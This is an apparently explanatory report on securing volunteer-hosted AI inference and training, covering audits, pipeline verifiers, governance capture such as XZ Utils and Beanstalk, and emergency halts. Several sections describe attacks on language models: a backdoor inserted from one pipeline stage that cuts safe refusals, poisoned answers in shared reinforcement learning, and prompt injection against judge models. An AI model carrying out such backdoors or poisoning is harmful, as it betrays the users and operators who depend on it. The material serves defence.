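The left side is the expected number of audits a day. The right side doesn't contain λ, so a busy worker needs no more audits a day than a quiet one. With a seven-day wait and audits that expose 90% of false answers, the minimum is 1 / (0.9 × 7) ≈ 0.16 a day. Lin and Zhang double it for safety, to about 0.32, or about one audit every three days. For a worker who completes 2,000 jobs a day, this means auditing one job in 6,300. The market audits newcomers more often, so a new worker at this speed would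 go through about 21 audits before the unpaid earnings reach their normal level.

An auditor can also accuse an honest worker by mistake, for example because two GPUs rounded differently. Let a be the chance that an audit of an honest answer leads to a false accusation. The worker then loses E, so the expected loss per job is p × a × E. If honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income this way, p × a × E must be no more than 0.01 × r. Deterrence requires p × E to be at least r / d. Both conditions can hold only if

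a ≤ 0.01 × d = 0.9%.

A longer wait for payment doesn't help, because it increases an honest worker's loss from a false accusation as much as a cheater's loss from being caught.

The 0.9% ceiling on *a* applies to the minimum number of audits. If the rate doubles to 0.32 audits a day, the ceiling falls to 0.45%. If *a* were still 0.9% at that rate, an honest worker would be falsely accused about once every 350 days and lose seven days' earnings each time, or about 2% of income. Appeals could reduce this loss.

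Nobody has shown that audits of language models are this accurate on mixed hardware. Lin and Zhang sent 16 requests with random word choice turned off to two models on BeeNet, and each model gave identical answers every time. All the requests went to machines labelled as having the same type of GPU, and they say the sample is too small to estimate a rate. To be 95% confident that a is below 0.45%, an operator would need about 660 audits of honest answers without a false accusation.

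The larger problem is that a saboteur may be willing to take the loss. Suppose a worker who completes 2,000 jobs a day starts falsifying every answer. With 0.32 audits a day, each with a 90% chance of exposing a false answer, the market would catch the worker after 3.5 days on average. By then, the worker would have sent out about 7,000 false answers.

The penalty is also tiny. A BeeNet owner earns $0.056 per million output tokens, so seven days' earnings come to about 78 cents, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer. That may deter someone trying to save a few cents of electricity, but not a competitor or a vandal. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that a worker might gain more than the payment from cheating, for instance by selling the prompts. A requester who depends on an answer should therefore buy it from two unrelated workers and compare the results.

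### Averaging updates from strangers

In the simplest form of shared training, every participant has a full copy of the model, trains it on different text and sends back an update. The operator averages the updates and applies the result. An ordinary average gives one participant too much influence. If nine participants propose changing a weight by 0.02 and the tenth proposes 50, the average is about 5. The median, which is the middle value when the proposed changes are sorted, is 0.02.

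*Robust averaging* methods limit the effect of extreme updates. Krum picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Bulyan repeats a similar selection and then ignores the most extreme values for each weight. CenteredClip limits how far any one update can pull the average away from a reference point. All three assume that most participants are honest. They can also discard useful work, because a host that trains on an unusual language may send an update that looks extreme.

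*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes an open run that trained a model of 72 billion weights by averaging participants' updates. Before averaging, the run scaled each update relative to the median size of all the updates, so a participant couldn't dominate a round by sending enormous numbers. It also used a scoring system called Gauntlet to select which participants' updates to include. In each round, a validator quickly checked every participant, for example to confirm that their copy of the model was up to date. For a few participants, it also applied the update to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved.

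The validator measured this on the text it had assigned to the participant and on other text. An honest update should help more with the assigned text. If it helped more with the other text, the participant received a negative score, because it had probably trained on something else. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports an earlier test with a model of 1.2 billion weights, in which the validator compared five participants in each of 20,000 rounds. Single scores varied a lot, but the order of the participants was consistent enough to separate good participants from bad fairly quickly.

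Scaling and scoring protect well against updates that make the model worse in general. They protect much less well against a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. An update can add a backdoor even if it is normal in size and improves the model's predictions on ordinary text.

### Why pipelines need different checks

In a pipeline such as Agora, no contributor computes an update for the whole model. Machines send each other *activations*, the intermediate numbers that pass forwards, and *gradients*, the corrections that pass back. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) explains why robust averaging doesn't work on these messages. A machine receives activations from only one machine in the stage before it, so it has nothing to compare them with. Activations also depend heavily on the text, so two honest machines processing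 different sentences send very different numbers. A false message affects every later stage, and the error may become noticeable only after it has passed through several honest machines.

Agora could still use robust averaging when machines in the same stage average their weights, but this would leave the messages between stages unchecked. Having a second machine repeat every calculation would expose false messages, but the repeated work would take up about half the system's capacity.

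In *Sentinel*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check pipelines with less computation. SENTINEL puts trusted machines called verifiers between the stages. The verifiers don't repeat the work, so they don't need GPUs. Most of the team also worked on Agora, and the method could run on Agora's trainers, which already pass the messages between stages.

1. For the first 1,000 training steps, only honest workers take part. Each verifier learns what normal messages look like.
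2. The verifier keeps a running average of the activations at its stage. At each step, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the average of the latest messages. It does the same for gradients, with 80% and 20%.
3. It measures how far each worker's message is from the running average in four ways, including the average difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign.
4. It flags a message if any of the four distances is far outside the recent range for honest workers. The limits adjust during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.
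5. It bans a worker after five flags, or at once for an extreme deviation. A worker can have a flag removed after 100 clean steps in a row.

When a verifier flags a worker, it warns the verifiers at later stages so that they don't blame honest machines for the resulting errors.

### How well SENTINEL worked

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model of 0.6 billion weights for 5,000 steps on 128 workers, eight in each of 16 stages. They made two workers in a stage malicious and let only a quarter of the attackers act at the same time.

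The F1 score in the table measures detection by combining *precision*, the share of banned workers who were malicious, and *recall*, the share of malicious workers whom the system banned. It is 100% only if both are 100%. Loss measures the model's prediction error, so lower is better. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82.

| What the malicious workers sent | F1 score | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
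|---|---|---|---|
| Activations that were all zero | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Random gradients | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients with carefully limited noise | 88% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with every sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model, usually within about 15 steps, but completely missed gradients with reversed signs. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the attacks it missed did only limited damage. This fits their mathematical result that a small enough deviation can move the model only a limited distance from where it would have ended up. The damage still included a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which means that the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average.

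In a harder test, three of the eight workers in each stage were malicious, used a mixture of attacks and all started at once. The F1 scores on three sets of text were between 87% and 90%, and the loss stayed close to normal. On one of these sets, about one in six of the banned workers was honest. This is a serious problem for a volunteer project, because wrongly banned volunteers are unlikely to come back.

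The results were weaker for larger models. On a model with 4 billion weights and 176 workers, SENTINEL missed nearly a third of the attackers, although the loss was only 0.05 higher than in a run without attacks. On a model with 1.2 billion weights, most of the workers SENTINEL banned for sending old activations were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues hadn't retuned the settings for that model, so better results may be possible.

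SENTINEL was also tested against an attacker who knew how the method worked and kept a similar running average to drift away slowly. It caught every such worker. Coordination was a bigger problem, because false alarms rose sharply once more than 60% of the malicious workers acted together.

SENTINEL depends on the operator to provide trusted verifiers, honest first and last stages, an honest start, and an honest majority in every stage. Agora comes close to meeting some of these conditions, since Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself. Its own machines in the middle stages would help maintain an honest majority there. Suppose each stage has 15 workers, and a quarter of the contributors are malicious and placed at random. If contributors supplied all 15 workers, there would be about an 8% chance of a malicious majority in at least one of the five middle stages. If Pluralis ran four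 of the 15 in each stage, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

Avraham and colleagues describe a monitor that shows the size of each Agora node's gradients. This could reveal crude attacks, but they don't describe a check like SENTINEL in the 2026 run.

*The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) found that errors small enough to pass as normal hardware differences can still ruin a model's answers, and that existing checks on activations often miss these errors or attribute them to an honest worker.

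### A backdoor from a single stage

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attacks that disrupt training. A backdoor is harder to notice than this kind of disruption because training appears to go well. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls one middle stage can add a backdoor, even though that stage handles neither the original text nor the model's answers.

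The researchers used a model with 1 billion weights that had already learned to refuse dangerous requests, and trained it further on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second of the pipeline's four stages. The attack barely changed the loss on test conversations. But when a dangerous request contained the trigger, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%. They then gave the finished model extra safety training, and the backdoor still worked on about 60% of such requests.

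The experiment was small, and no honest machine shared the attacker's stage, which favoured the attacker. In Agora, averaging with other machines would dilute the change, though perhaps not enough if the attacker kept repeating it. The attacker also needed the original model and had to know which layers the stage contained. Both are easy to get when a project trains a public model further. A run that starts from random weights, like Agora's, gives an attacker no finished model to prepare with.

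Operators shouldn't treat a normal loss as evidence that nobody has added a backdoor. Extra safety training is worth doing, but it isn't guaranteed to remove one. Searching for triggers is also unreliable, because operators don't know which phrases to try. They can go back to an earlier copy of the model, but only if they know when the poisoning began.

### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

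Some projects share the model's written answers instead of numerical updates. Each participant's model answers questions and sends the answers to the others. Every participant scores all the answers and trains its own model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief* explains that robust averaging doesn't help here because it looks for unusual numbers, while these participants exchange text.

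A typical score depends only on whether the final answer is correct and in the right format, but training then reinforces every word of a high-scoring answer. An attacker can therefore send a correct answer that also contains unwanted content, and the other models learn both.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested four such attacks, mostly with models of 1.5 billion weights. One participant in four was malicious. Two defences were available. In the *probability check*, each participant uses its own model to check whether every token in an answer was among the 50 most likely at that point. In the *judge check*, a separate model with 14 billion weights reads each answer and sets the score to zero if it finds a mistake or anything malicious.

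| What the attacker added | Effect on honest models | Probability check | Judge check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100% of answers contained it within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false sum, 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% of the relevant answers repeated it | Didn't stop it | Honest models learned it, then unlearned it after round 50 |
| A software library that an attacker could control | More than half of the programs used it | Stopped it | Stopped it |
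| Needless length | Answers became more than twice as long | Didn't stop it | Didn't stop it |

The probability check takes little compute, but it requires all participants to have the same model. It probably failed on the false sum because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =", even if the model would rarely choose it. If all participants could reproduce each other's calculations exactly, they could regenerate an answer and reject it if the results differed. This is the same as the two-copy check and has the same difficulty with different GPUs.

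The judge check works with mixed models but needs careful testing. In a separate test, the 14-billion-weight judge accepted fewer than 4% of the poisoned answers when it had to reason before deciding, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good ones. Without the reasoning step, it accepted 86% of the answers that contained the irrelevant phrase. A judge with 32 billion weights accepted 37% of them even with reasoning, so a larger judge isn't always better. Blagoev and colleagues report that the judge stopped the attack on code, but according to Gensyn's summary of the same research, they couldn't use the judge successfully on code tasks. A coding project should test a judge on its own tasks before relying on it.

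None of the four attacks tried to get around the defences. A real attacker could add text meant to persuade the judge, a form of prompt injection. Keeping the correct answers secret doesn't help much. In two tests, attackers without the answer key treated their own model's most common answer as correct and did about as well as attackers who had the key.

Two changes to a project's rules would help more. The operator can cap the length of answers for each task, which limits the one attack that neither check stopped. It can also assign the questions and have several participants answer each one. If participants choose their own questions, a malicious participant can send every answer to a question, so no honest answer competes with theirs. When participants chose their own questions, the false-sum attack worked almost as well with a much smaller share of malicious participants. When everyone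 answered the same questions, the irrelevant-phrase attack failed if very few participants were malicious.

### When a corrupted model endangers the hosts

A false result or poisoned update usually harms only the project. Whether it can also harm a volunteer's PC depends on what the PC does with the model's output.

| What the host does | What a corrupted model could do to it |
|---|---|
| Computes one stage of a model | Waste its electricity |
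| Answers prompts and returns the text | Waste more electricity through long answers |
| Trains its own model on other participants' answers | Corrupt that model, which becomes dangerous if the owner later gives it tools |
| Runs model-written code to grade it | Run a harmful program inside the sandbox |
| Runs the model as an agent | Carry out harmful commands with the agent's permissions |

The software library attack shows how poisoning can reach a host. An attacker could keep the library harmless during training, so that every program that uses it passes its tests, and then publish a malicious version after the models have learned to use it. A host that downloads the library while grading a program would then run the malicious code. The poisoned model's programs don't need to look harmful, so a judge that reads them may find nothing wrong.

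A task environment with no network and a fixed set of packages prevents this, because the program fails when it can't download the library. The model is still dangerous to anyone who later runs its programs on an ordinary computer. An operator who publishes a coding model should therefore list every library that the model's test programs use and investigate any that the project didn't supply.

A backdoor is the main danger for agents, and none of these checks can rule one out. A volunteer should choose an agent's tools and permissions on the assumption that some prompt could trigger harmful behavior, even in a model that has passed every test.

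## Preventing a takeover of the project's rules and code

Signatures and credentials don't protect against someone who has gained the right to issue them. An attacker who becomes a trusted developer or wins a vote can use the project's own procedures to change its code and rules, and every technical check will pass.

### The powers worth capturing

| Power | What someone who captured it could do | A rule that makes this harder |
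|---|---|---|
| Merging code (adding changes to the official source) | Put a harmful program into a later release | Two people other than the author approve every change |
| Appointing key holders | Hand the other powers to allies | New keys count only after public notice and a long wait |
| Changing admission rules | Let in hostile machines and shut out critics | The people who run the admission service don't write its rules |
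| Choosing the model's objectives | Train the model to favour a product or to obey harmful requests | The project announces changes to training data, scoring and standing instructions in advance |
| Spending funds | Pay themselves, buy votes or stop paying reviewers | A monthly limit, and signers who hold no code keys |

The power to appoint key holders is the most valuable, because whoever has it can use it to gain all the others. A change of objectives is probably the hardest to notice from a volunteer's PC, since a host that computes one stage of a medical model would do the same arithmetic if the project started training a model for something else.

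### How an attacker became a maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that many Linux systems use. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan took over much of his role.

Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change in October 2021 and followed it with more useful work. From April 2022, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that health problems limited what he could do and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. These accounts were probably fake, since many of their email addresses never appeared elsewhere online.

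By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could merge code, and The Intercept (2024) reports that they didn't need anyone else's approval. In March 2023, Jia Tan published their first release and redirected the bug reports from Google's fuzzing service to themselves. In January 2024, they moved the project's web page to a service they controlled.

The attack began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added code disguised as compressed test files. The next day, they published version 5.6.0. Its release archive, the package that Linux distributions download and compile, included an altered build script that wasn't in the source repository. During compilation, the script extracted the hidden code and built it into the compression library. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, so the attacker could run any command there without logging in.

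Someone who reviewed only the repository could have seen the test files but not the script that activated them. Collin writes in a statement on the project's website that the files are harmless without that script (Tukaani, 2024). He also confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both bad releases, so checking the signatures would not have revealed the problem.

Andres Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, found the attack after noticing that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Others had seen the memory errors on 4 March, but Jia Tan gave a false explanation and released version 5.6.1 with an updated back door. Freund alerted Debian privately on 28 March, 33 days after the first bad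 release. Few distributions had adopted the compromised code by then, mostly in pre-release versions.

### Review and release rules after XZ

Each part of the attack suggests a rule for a volunteer AI project.

| What happened | Rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan could merge code alone | Two other people approve every change, including a maintainer's | Fake identities approve each other's changes |
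| The release contained a script missing from the repository | An automatic process builds each release from reviewed source, and the signers repeat the build | Reviewers approve a harmful change |
| Test files hid a program | The repository includes the code that generates each test file, and the build can't read test files | Some real test files are impossible to regenerate |
| One person wrote code, published releases and received bug reports | Different people do these jobs | They collude |
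| The author explained away the errors | Someone else finds the cause before the next release | The attack causes no visible errors |
| Strangers pressed a tired maintainer for a successor | New maintainers need public notice and a sponsor who knows them | A patient attacker wins over a sponsor |

After the attack, Arch Linux began building XZ from the repository instead of the release archive, and Haiku, another operating system, made a similar change. Building from the repository would have left out the altered script. An attacker with merging rights could have put the script in the repository too, but reviewers would then have had a chance to see it.

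Requiring two approvals gives little protection if one person controls both accounts. An account named Hans Jansen supplied a change in 2023 that the back door later relied on, and returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt XZ version 5.6.1. The name otherwise doesn't appear online. If XZ had accepted any two accounts as reviewers, Hans Jansen could have been one of them. At least one reviewer should therefore be someone whom other maintainers have met or whose employer can confirm their identity, though anonymous people could still contribute code.

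A small project may not have three suitable people. Releasing less often or paying for reviews would be better than letting one person publish programs to thousands of home computers.

Model weights could hide a program, just as the test files could, so the build process should never open them. If it did, a short script could extract the program, even from weights in a safe format.

### How borrowed votes took over Beanstalk

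Some projects let holders of a tradable token vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, worked roughly this way until an attack on 17 April 2022 cost it about $182 million. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) puts the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

Approved proposals normally took effect after seven days. Cyfrin Updraft explains that an emergency route cut this wait to one day for proposals supported by 67% of the voting power.

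The attacker submitted a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025), the proposal referred to a program that the attacker hadn't yet put on the blockchain, so nobody could read the code during the one-day wait. The attacker then took out a *flash loan* of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays the loan within it. The attacker used the money to get the necessary votes, approved the proposal, took the project's funds and repaid the loan, all in one transaction.

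Beanstalk's program ran as its developers had written it. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* identifies the cause as the program counting the votes each account held when it tallied them, instead of those held at an earlier fixed point. The project's leaders also acknowledged that the count wasn't resistant to flash loans, in a statement quoted by The Paypers.

The security auditor, Omniscia, said the code in use differed from the code it had checked, but Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers rejected its account. Even a good audit may overlook an attack that follows the rules. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 28 real incidents in token-voting organisations and found that 14 involved gaining control of tokens, whereas almost all the problems that audits found were flaws in code.

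A waiting period helps only if people can read what will take effect. The project should publish the complete code before the wait begins, and voters should approve its digest. In the 2023 attack on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, the attacker won approval for a program resembling an earlier one, then destroyed it and put malicious code in its place. These steps would also have stopped that attack, because the malicious code's digest would not have matched the approved one.

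### What it takes to outvote 10% of tokens

Suppose a project has 100 million tokens worth $1 each and a treasury of $5 million. Holders of 10 million tokens reliably vote no on harmful proposals, and nobody else votes. An attacker who borrows 10,000,001 tokens can then pass a harmful proposal by simple majority. This example assumes 10% turnout before the attacker votes, but Feichtinger and colleagues found that only about 5% of all tokens took part in an average vote.

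The table tests several rules against this attacker. The interest figures assume an ordinary loan at 10% a year.

| Voting rule | Tokens the attacker needs | Interest | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Just over 10% | None | A flash loan is enough, apart from its fee |
| Majority, with at least 15% of tokens voting | Just over 10% | None | The no votes help reach the quorum |
| Majority, with at least 30% voting | 20% | None | Most honest proposals fail too |
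| Two-thirds of votes cast | 20% | None | A larger flash loan is enough |
| Majority, counting only tokens held for three days | Just over 10% | $8,200 | An ordinary loan is enough |
| Majority, using each holder's average balance over 30 days | Just over 10%, held for all 30 days | $82,000 | A patient attacker can still profit |
| Majority, with votes proportional to locking time | Just over 40%, if locked for one year | $4 million | Long-standing holders gain power |

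A *quorum*, the minimum turnout for a valid vote, can help an attacker when opponents vote. If the quorum is 30% and opponents with 10% of the eligible votes vote no, the attacker needs only 20% to pass a proposal. If the opponents stayed away, the attacker would need 30%. Counting only yes votes towards the quorum solves this, but honest proposals would then also need 30% support, which is hard to get in a project where few people vote.

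Waiting periods stop flash loans, because the borrower can't keep the tokens beyond one transaction, but they don't stop someone who can offer collateral for an ordinary loan. Averaging balances over 30 days is a stronger protection. Someone who held tokens for only three of those days would get a tenth of the votes those tokens would otherwise carry, and would need more tokens than exist to outvote the opponents.

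Of these rules, vote locking is the strongest against borrowers. Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets holders lock tokens for up to four years and bases their votes on how many tokens they locked and how much time remains. In the example, the opponents have locked their 10% for four years, so an attacker willing to lock tokens for one year needs four times as many. A borrower couldn't return locked tokens to the lender, and a buyer would lose money if the attack lowered the token's price. Wango and colleagues report no successful flash-loan attack on Curve's voting.

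Locking doesn't stop bribery, because someone can pay existing holders for their votes without acquiring any tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues studied one service that rents out votes, Paladin Lending, and found that it offered too few for an attack that relied on it alone. Buying tokens can also be difficult. The two exchanges they examined had enough tokens for sale to outvote the usual turnout in only two of the organisations they studied, though other exchanges may have had more.

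A further wait between approval and execution gives people time to leave or a council time to cancel the proposal, though it doesn't change the vote. The wait must also apply to every other way of gaining the same power. UPCX, a payment network, imposed waiting periods on users and proposals but not on its administrators. In April 2025, an attacker who had taken over an administrator's wallet removed the withdrawal delay and transferred 18.4 million tokens, in an attack that Wango and colleagues value at $70 million.

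A waiting period also protects a project only if someone is paying attention. At Synthetify, an inactive trading project, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone would object. Nobody did, so the attacker hid a theft in another proposal, which passed after a seven-day vote. Members of Indexed Finance narrowly defeated an attacker in November 2023 after a founder asked them to vote. Days later, a second attacker bought so many tokens that the members couldn't outvote them. The community's only leverage was an earlier proposal that would have locked the funds away from everyone permanently, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

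### Four ways to divide control

| Arrangement | Case for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single operator | Decides quickly, and volunteers know who is responsible | A stolen account, a sale of the company or a change of mind affects everyone |
| Small council | No member can act alone, and members can study each change | Members depend on one employer, choose their own successors or appoint a fraudster |
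| Token voting | Splitting tokens among fake identities brings no extra votes | An attacker buys or borrows votes, and few honest holders take part |
| Open Inference Market's staged transfer | Starts with an accountable operator, and each step produces public evidence | The operator stops partway or keeps a power that the plan leaves out |

A single operator is a reasonable choice for a new project, as long as volunteers can leave easily. A council is safer once a project has enough trustworthy people. After they were attacked, Beanstalk and Indexed Finance gave control of important actions to wallets that require several people's signatures. But a council has to know who its members are. Wonderland, another token-voting organisation, discovered that its treasury manager was a convicted criminal who had hidden his identity.

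Token voting is a poor fit for volunteer-hosted AI because it gives power to people with money, who may not own any of the machines at risk. One vote per machine isn't a good substitute, since an attacker can register machines that don't exist.

Lin and Zhang propose transferring four powers from the Open Inference Market's operator in stages:

1. Independent owners supply the GPUs.
2. A public log, watched by independent monitors, records every job.
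3. Auditors outside the gateway judge the work.
4. Several operators honour the same receipts and verdicts, so the market can continue if one of them leaves.

BeeNet is at the first stage, and its operator still runs the audits. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that accounts and verdicts depend on the operator until the second and third stages are complete. A larger gap for volunteers is that none of the four powers covers the software that workers install or the rules for admitting them, so the original operator could complete all four transfers and still control every worker's updates.

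For a project with a few hundred volunteers, a small council probably works best, with members from different organisations and separate people responsible for code, admission and money. Volunteers could vote to delay a change but not to approve one. An attacker with many fake identities could then slow the project down, but couldn't use them to install anything. Urgent security repairs would need to be exempt from these delays, but would require more council signatures.

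### The 2026 dispute over Bittensor

Bittensor is divided into *subnets*, each of which rewards participants for a particular kind of AI work. Covenant AI, the company behind the Covenant-72B model, ran three subnets and announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of effectively controlling the three people who approve network upgrades. Dare also said that Steeves had suspended rewards to Covenant's subnets, removed the team's power to moderate its chat channels, withdrawn its subnet infrastructure and used large token sales to pressure the company.

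Steeves responded the next day that he couldn't suspend rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they weren't running, and the sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the infrastructure claim meant. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the upgrade council.

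Both accounts of the rewards could be partly right. Steeves said his sales affected the rewards in the same way as anyone else's. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's rewards by selling, without any special privilege.

The project's documentation supports Dare's broader point that control is concentrated. Bittensor's *Governance* says that a council called the Triumvirate approves privileged changes using three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and that there is no on-chain voting. This doesn't show that Steeves directs the other key holders. RaoFoundation's *Runtime 448 (proposed)* recommends that council members rebuild an upgrade themselves and compare it byte for byte with the proposed version before signing, which is a useful safeguard against an attack like the one on XZ.

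Bittensor has designed a replacement, but Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, describes it as not yet deployed. Up to 20 approved members would submit proposals, and two of the three council members would have to approve each one within seven days. Up to 32 major stakeholders and subnet owners would then review the proposal for 24 hours, or up to two days if enough of them objected. With all 32 places filled, 17 votes against would cancel a proposal and 24 in favour would put it into effect immediately. Otherwise, it would take effect when the review period ended.

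The plan protects well against borrowed votes. It fixes the list of voters when the review opens, and a stakeholder needs about 30 days of recorded holdings to qualify for a seat. Its main weakness is the review period, because silence counts as consent and the period lasts one day, no longer than the wait that failed to stop the attack on Beanstalk. Council members would also have to approve any change to the council's membership, so two of the three could block their own replacement.

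Steeves first responded to Covenant's departure by proposing that ownership of a subnet depend on how long a team commits its tokens. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a version in which challengers could take over subnets more than a year old, once the council switches the feature on. This wouldn't change who approves upgrades to the whole network.

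### Refusing an update or leaving for a fork

If a takeover succeeds, a volunteer can still refuse the next update. The project may then reject the old version, and a volunteer who still refuses the update would have to leave. Flaws in the old version also stay unfixed, so a volunteer who distrusts a release should stop the workload and close its port until the dispute is over.

Volunteers can also move to a *fork*, a separate version of the project built from a copy of its code. In 2016, an attacker stole about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Most of the Ethereum community adopted a changed version of the blockchain that reversed the theft, while those who preferred the original rules continued the original version as Ethereum Classic.

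An AI project is harder to fork than ordinary software because the new group needs the complete model as well as the code. Agora's contributors, for example, had no copies of the model's first and last stages. An operator who wants volunteers to have a real choice should regularly publish the full weights, under a licence that allows others to continue the work, and store copies with at least two independent organisations. A similar precaution helped Collin, who had kept sole control of XZ's original website and its copy of the source and so still had them when GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts.

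A fork also needs new signing keys and its own admission service. An impostor can announce a fork as easily as an honest group can. Before joining, volunteers should check that people they already trust from the old project support the fork, and run the sandbox test again.

If a host automatically installs each release as soon as it comes out, the new owners' program may be running before the volunteer hears about the takeover and can refuse it. That program could also turn off the waiting period or replace the list of trusted keys. The update program should therefore run outside the workload's sandbox, with settings that only the volunteer can change. It can install ordinary releases after the usual three days, but should need the volunteer's approval to accept new key holders, a different download address, new tools or wider network access.

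A three-day wait would not have been long enough to avoid the XZ attack. Most Linux users escaped it because their distributions test new software in pre-release versions first. A volunteer project could similarly offer a slower series of releases that stays about six weeks behind the newest version and receives only security fixes in between. Bittensor's participants have less choice about the network's shared rules, because an upgrade takes effect on the blockchain once the council signs it. Anyone who objects has to leave, as Covenant AI did.

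## Stopping the system and recovering machines

Refusing an update protects only volunteers who hear of the danger in time. If a hostile program is already running on some hosts, somebody has to notice it, stop it and repair the damage.

### Signs a volunteer can see

Unusual activity is easier to spot with a record of what is normal. Soon after joining a project, the volunteer can write down which programs the workload runs, which addresses it contacts, how busy it keeps the GPU and what the PC starts automatically.

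Huntress found renamed BOINC clients on machines that had joined the fake BOINC servers. Some were called `SecurityHealthService.exe` or `trustedinstaller.exe`, which sound like parts of Windows, and others were called just `.exe`. The files were in users' AppData folders, where Windows doesn't keep its own components. One type of scheduled task that started them misspelled Mozilla as "Moziila" in its name. On one PC, the renamed client had an open connection to a fake server, which would have appeared in a list of active connections.

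A GPU that is still busy after the volunteer has stopped the workload is another warning sign, though it can have a harmless cause. Presearch, a search engine that runs on participants' computers, tells owners that its node keeps running after they close the terminal window. The launch command in *Hosting a virtual node*, the instructions for the university project PINOT, sets Docker to always restart the container, so it can come back when the PC restarts. The volunteer should turn off automatic starting, stop the workload again and reboot. If the load still returns, the volunteer should disconnect the PC.

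The volunteer should also check the router's list of connections and a plug that measures power, because a program that controls the kernel can hide from every tool on the PC but not easily from these.

### Signs an operator can see

Agora's monitoring program looks for two clear warning signs, unauthorised peers and forged training reports. If an admitted machine forges a report, the program records its identity so that the operator can bar it. According to Avraham and colleagues, the operator also gets alerts about unusual network traffic, a stage losing contact with its peers, or a sudden rise in the model's error. But contributors' machines measure much of this themselves, and a compromised machine can report normal figures.

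A single host failure is routine in a system like Agora, which lost about 15 machines a day during its public run. But if twenty hosts fail within a few minutes, the operator should check what they have in common, such as a software version, pipeline stage, internet provider or owner. A shared software version suggests a bad release or an attack on a flaw in that version.

The cause may also be the operator's own equipment. An outage report from OpenAI describes a protective mechanism that had paused some scheduling while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several of the programs that run OpenAI's models out of service, causing a disruption of about 30 minutes. An operator who mistook such a fault for an attack might bar many honest volunteers.

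### Three ways to stop a machine

| Stop | Who can trigger it | Who can abuse it | Machines it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local switch | The volunteer | Someone who lends many machines and withdraws them together | Every other host |
| Refusal to renew credentials | The operator | An operator who wants to exclude critics, or an intruder in the admission service | Machines whose credentials are still valid, and programs that don't need the network |
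| Signed halt order | A set number of key holders | Anyone who steals enough halt keys | Hosts that are offline, cut off from the order or running altered software |

The volunteer's local off switch should be outside the sandbox. A stop button in the project's own program works only if that program responds to it, and a hostile program can ignore it. The volunteer can instead power off the virtual machine from the host, which doesn't depend on the program. If the host no longer responds properly, the volunteer can unplug the network cable.

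**Refusing renewal** cuts a machine off from honest peers but doesn't switch it off. An Agora worker running the official software shuts itself down if it loses contact with its peers, so the refusal would probably stop it too. But an altered client can keep running, and a hostile program can keep reading the volunteer's files.

**A signed halt order** is a command for hosts to stop the workload. It should name the project and the affected versions, and include a serial number and an expiry time so that nobody can reuse an old order. The update installer should carry out the order because it runs outside the workload's sandbox.

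Halting the system should take fewer signatures than restarting it, for example two of five to halt and three to restart. A false halt mostly wastes computing time, although in a paid system volunteers also lose earnings. Requiring three signatures to restart prevents someone with two stolen keys from cancelling a genuine halt.

Agora has a simple version of such an order. To test how the system copes with failures, Avraham and colleagues connected a temporary machine to the shared directory and wrote a signal there that made chosen machines quit. They don't describe signing this signal. Any admitted peer can write to the directory, so a public project would need signed signals to keep participants from stopping each other's machines.

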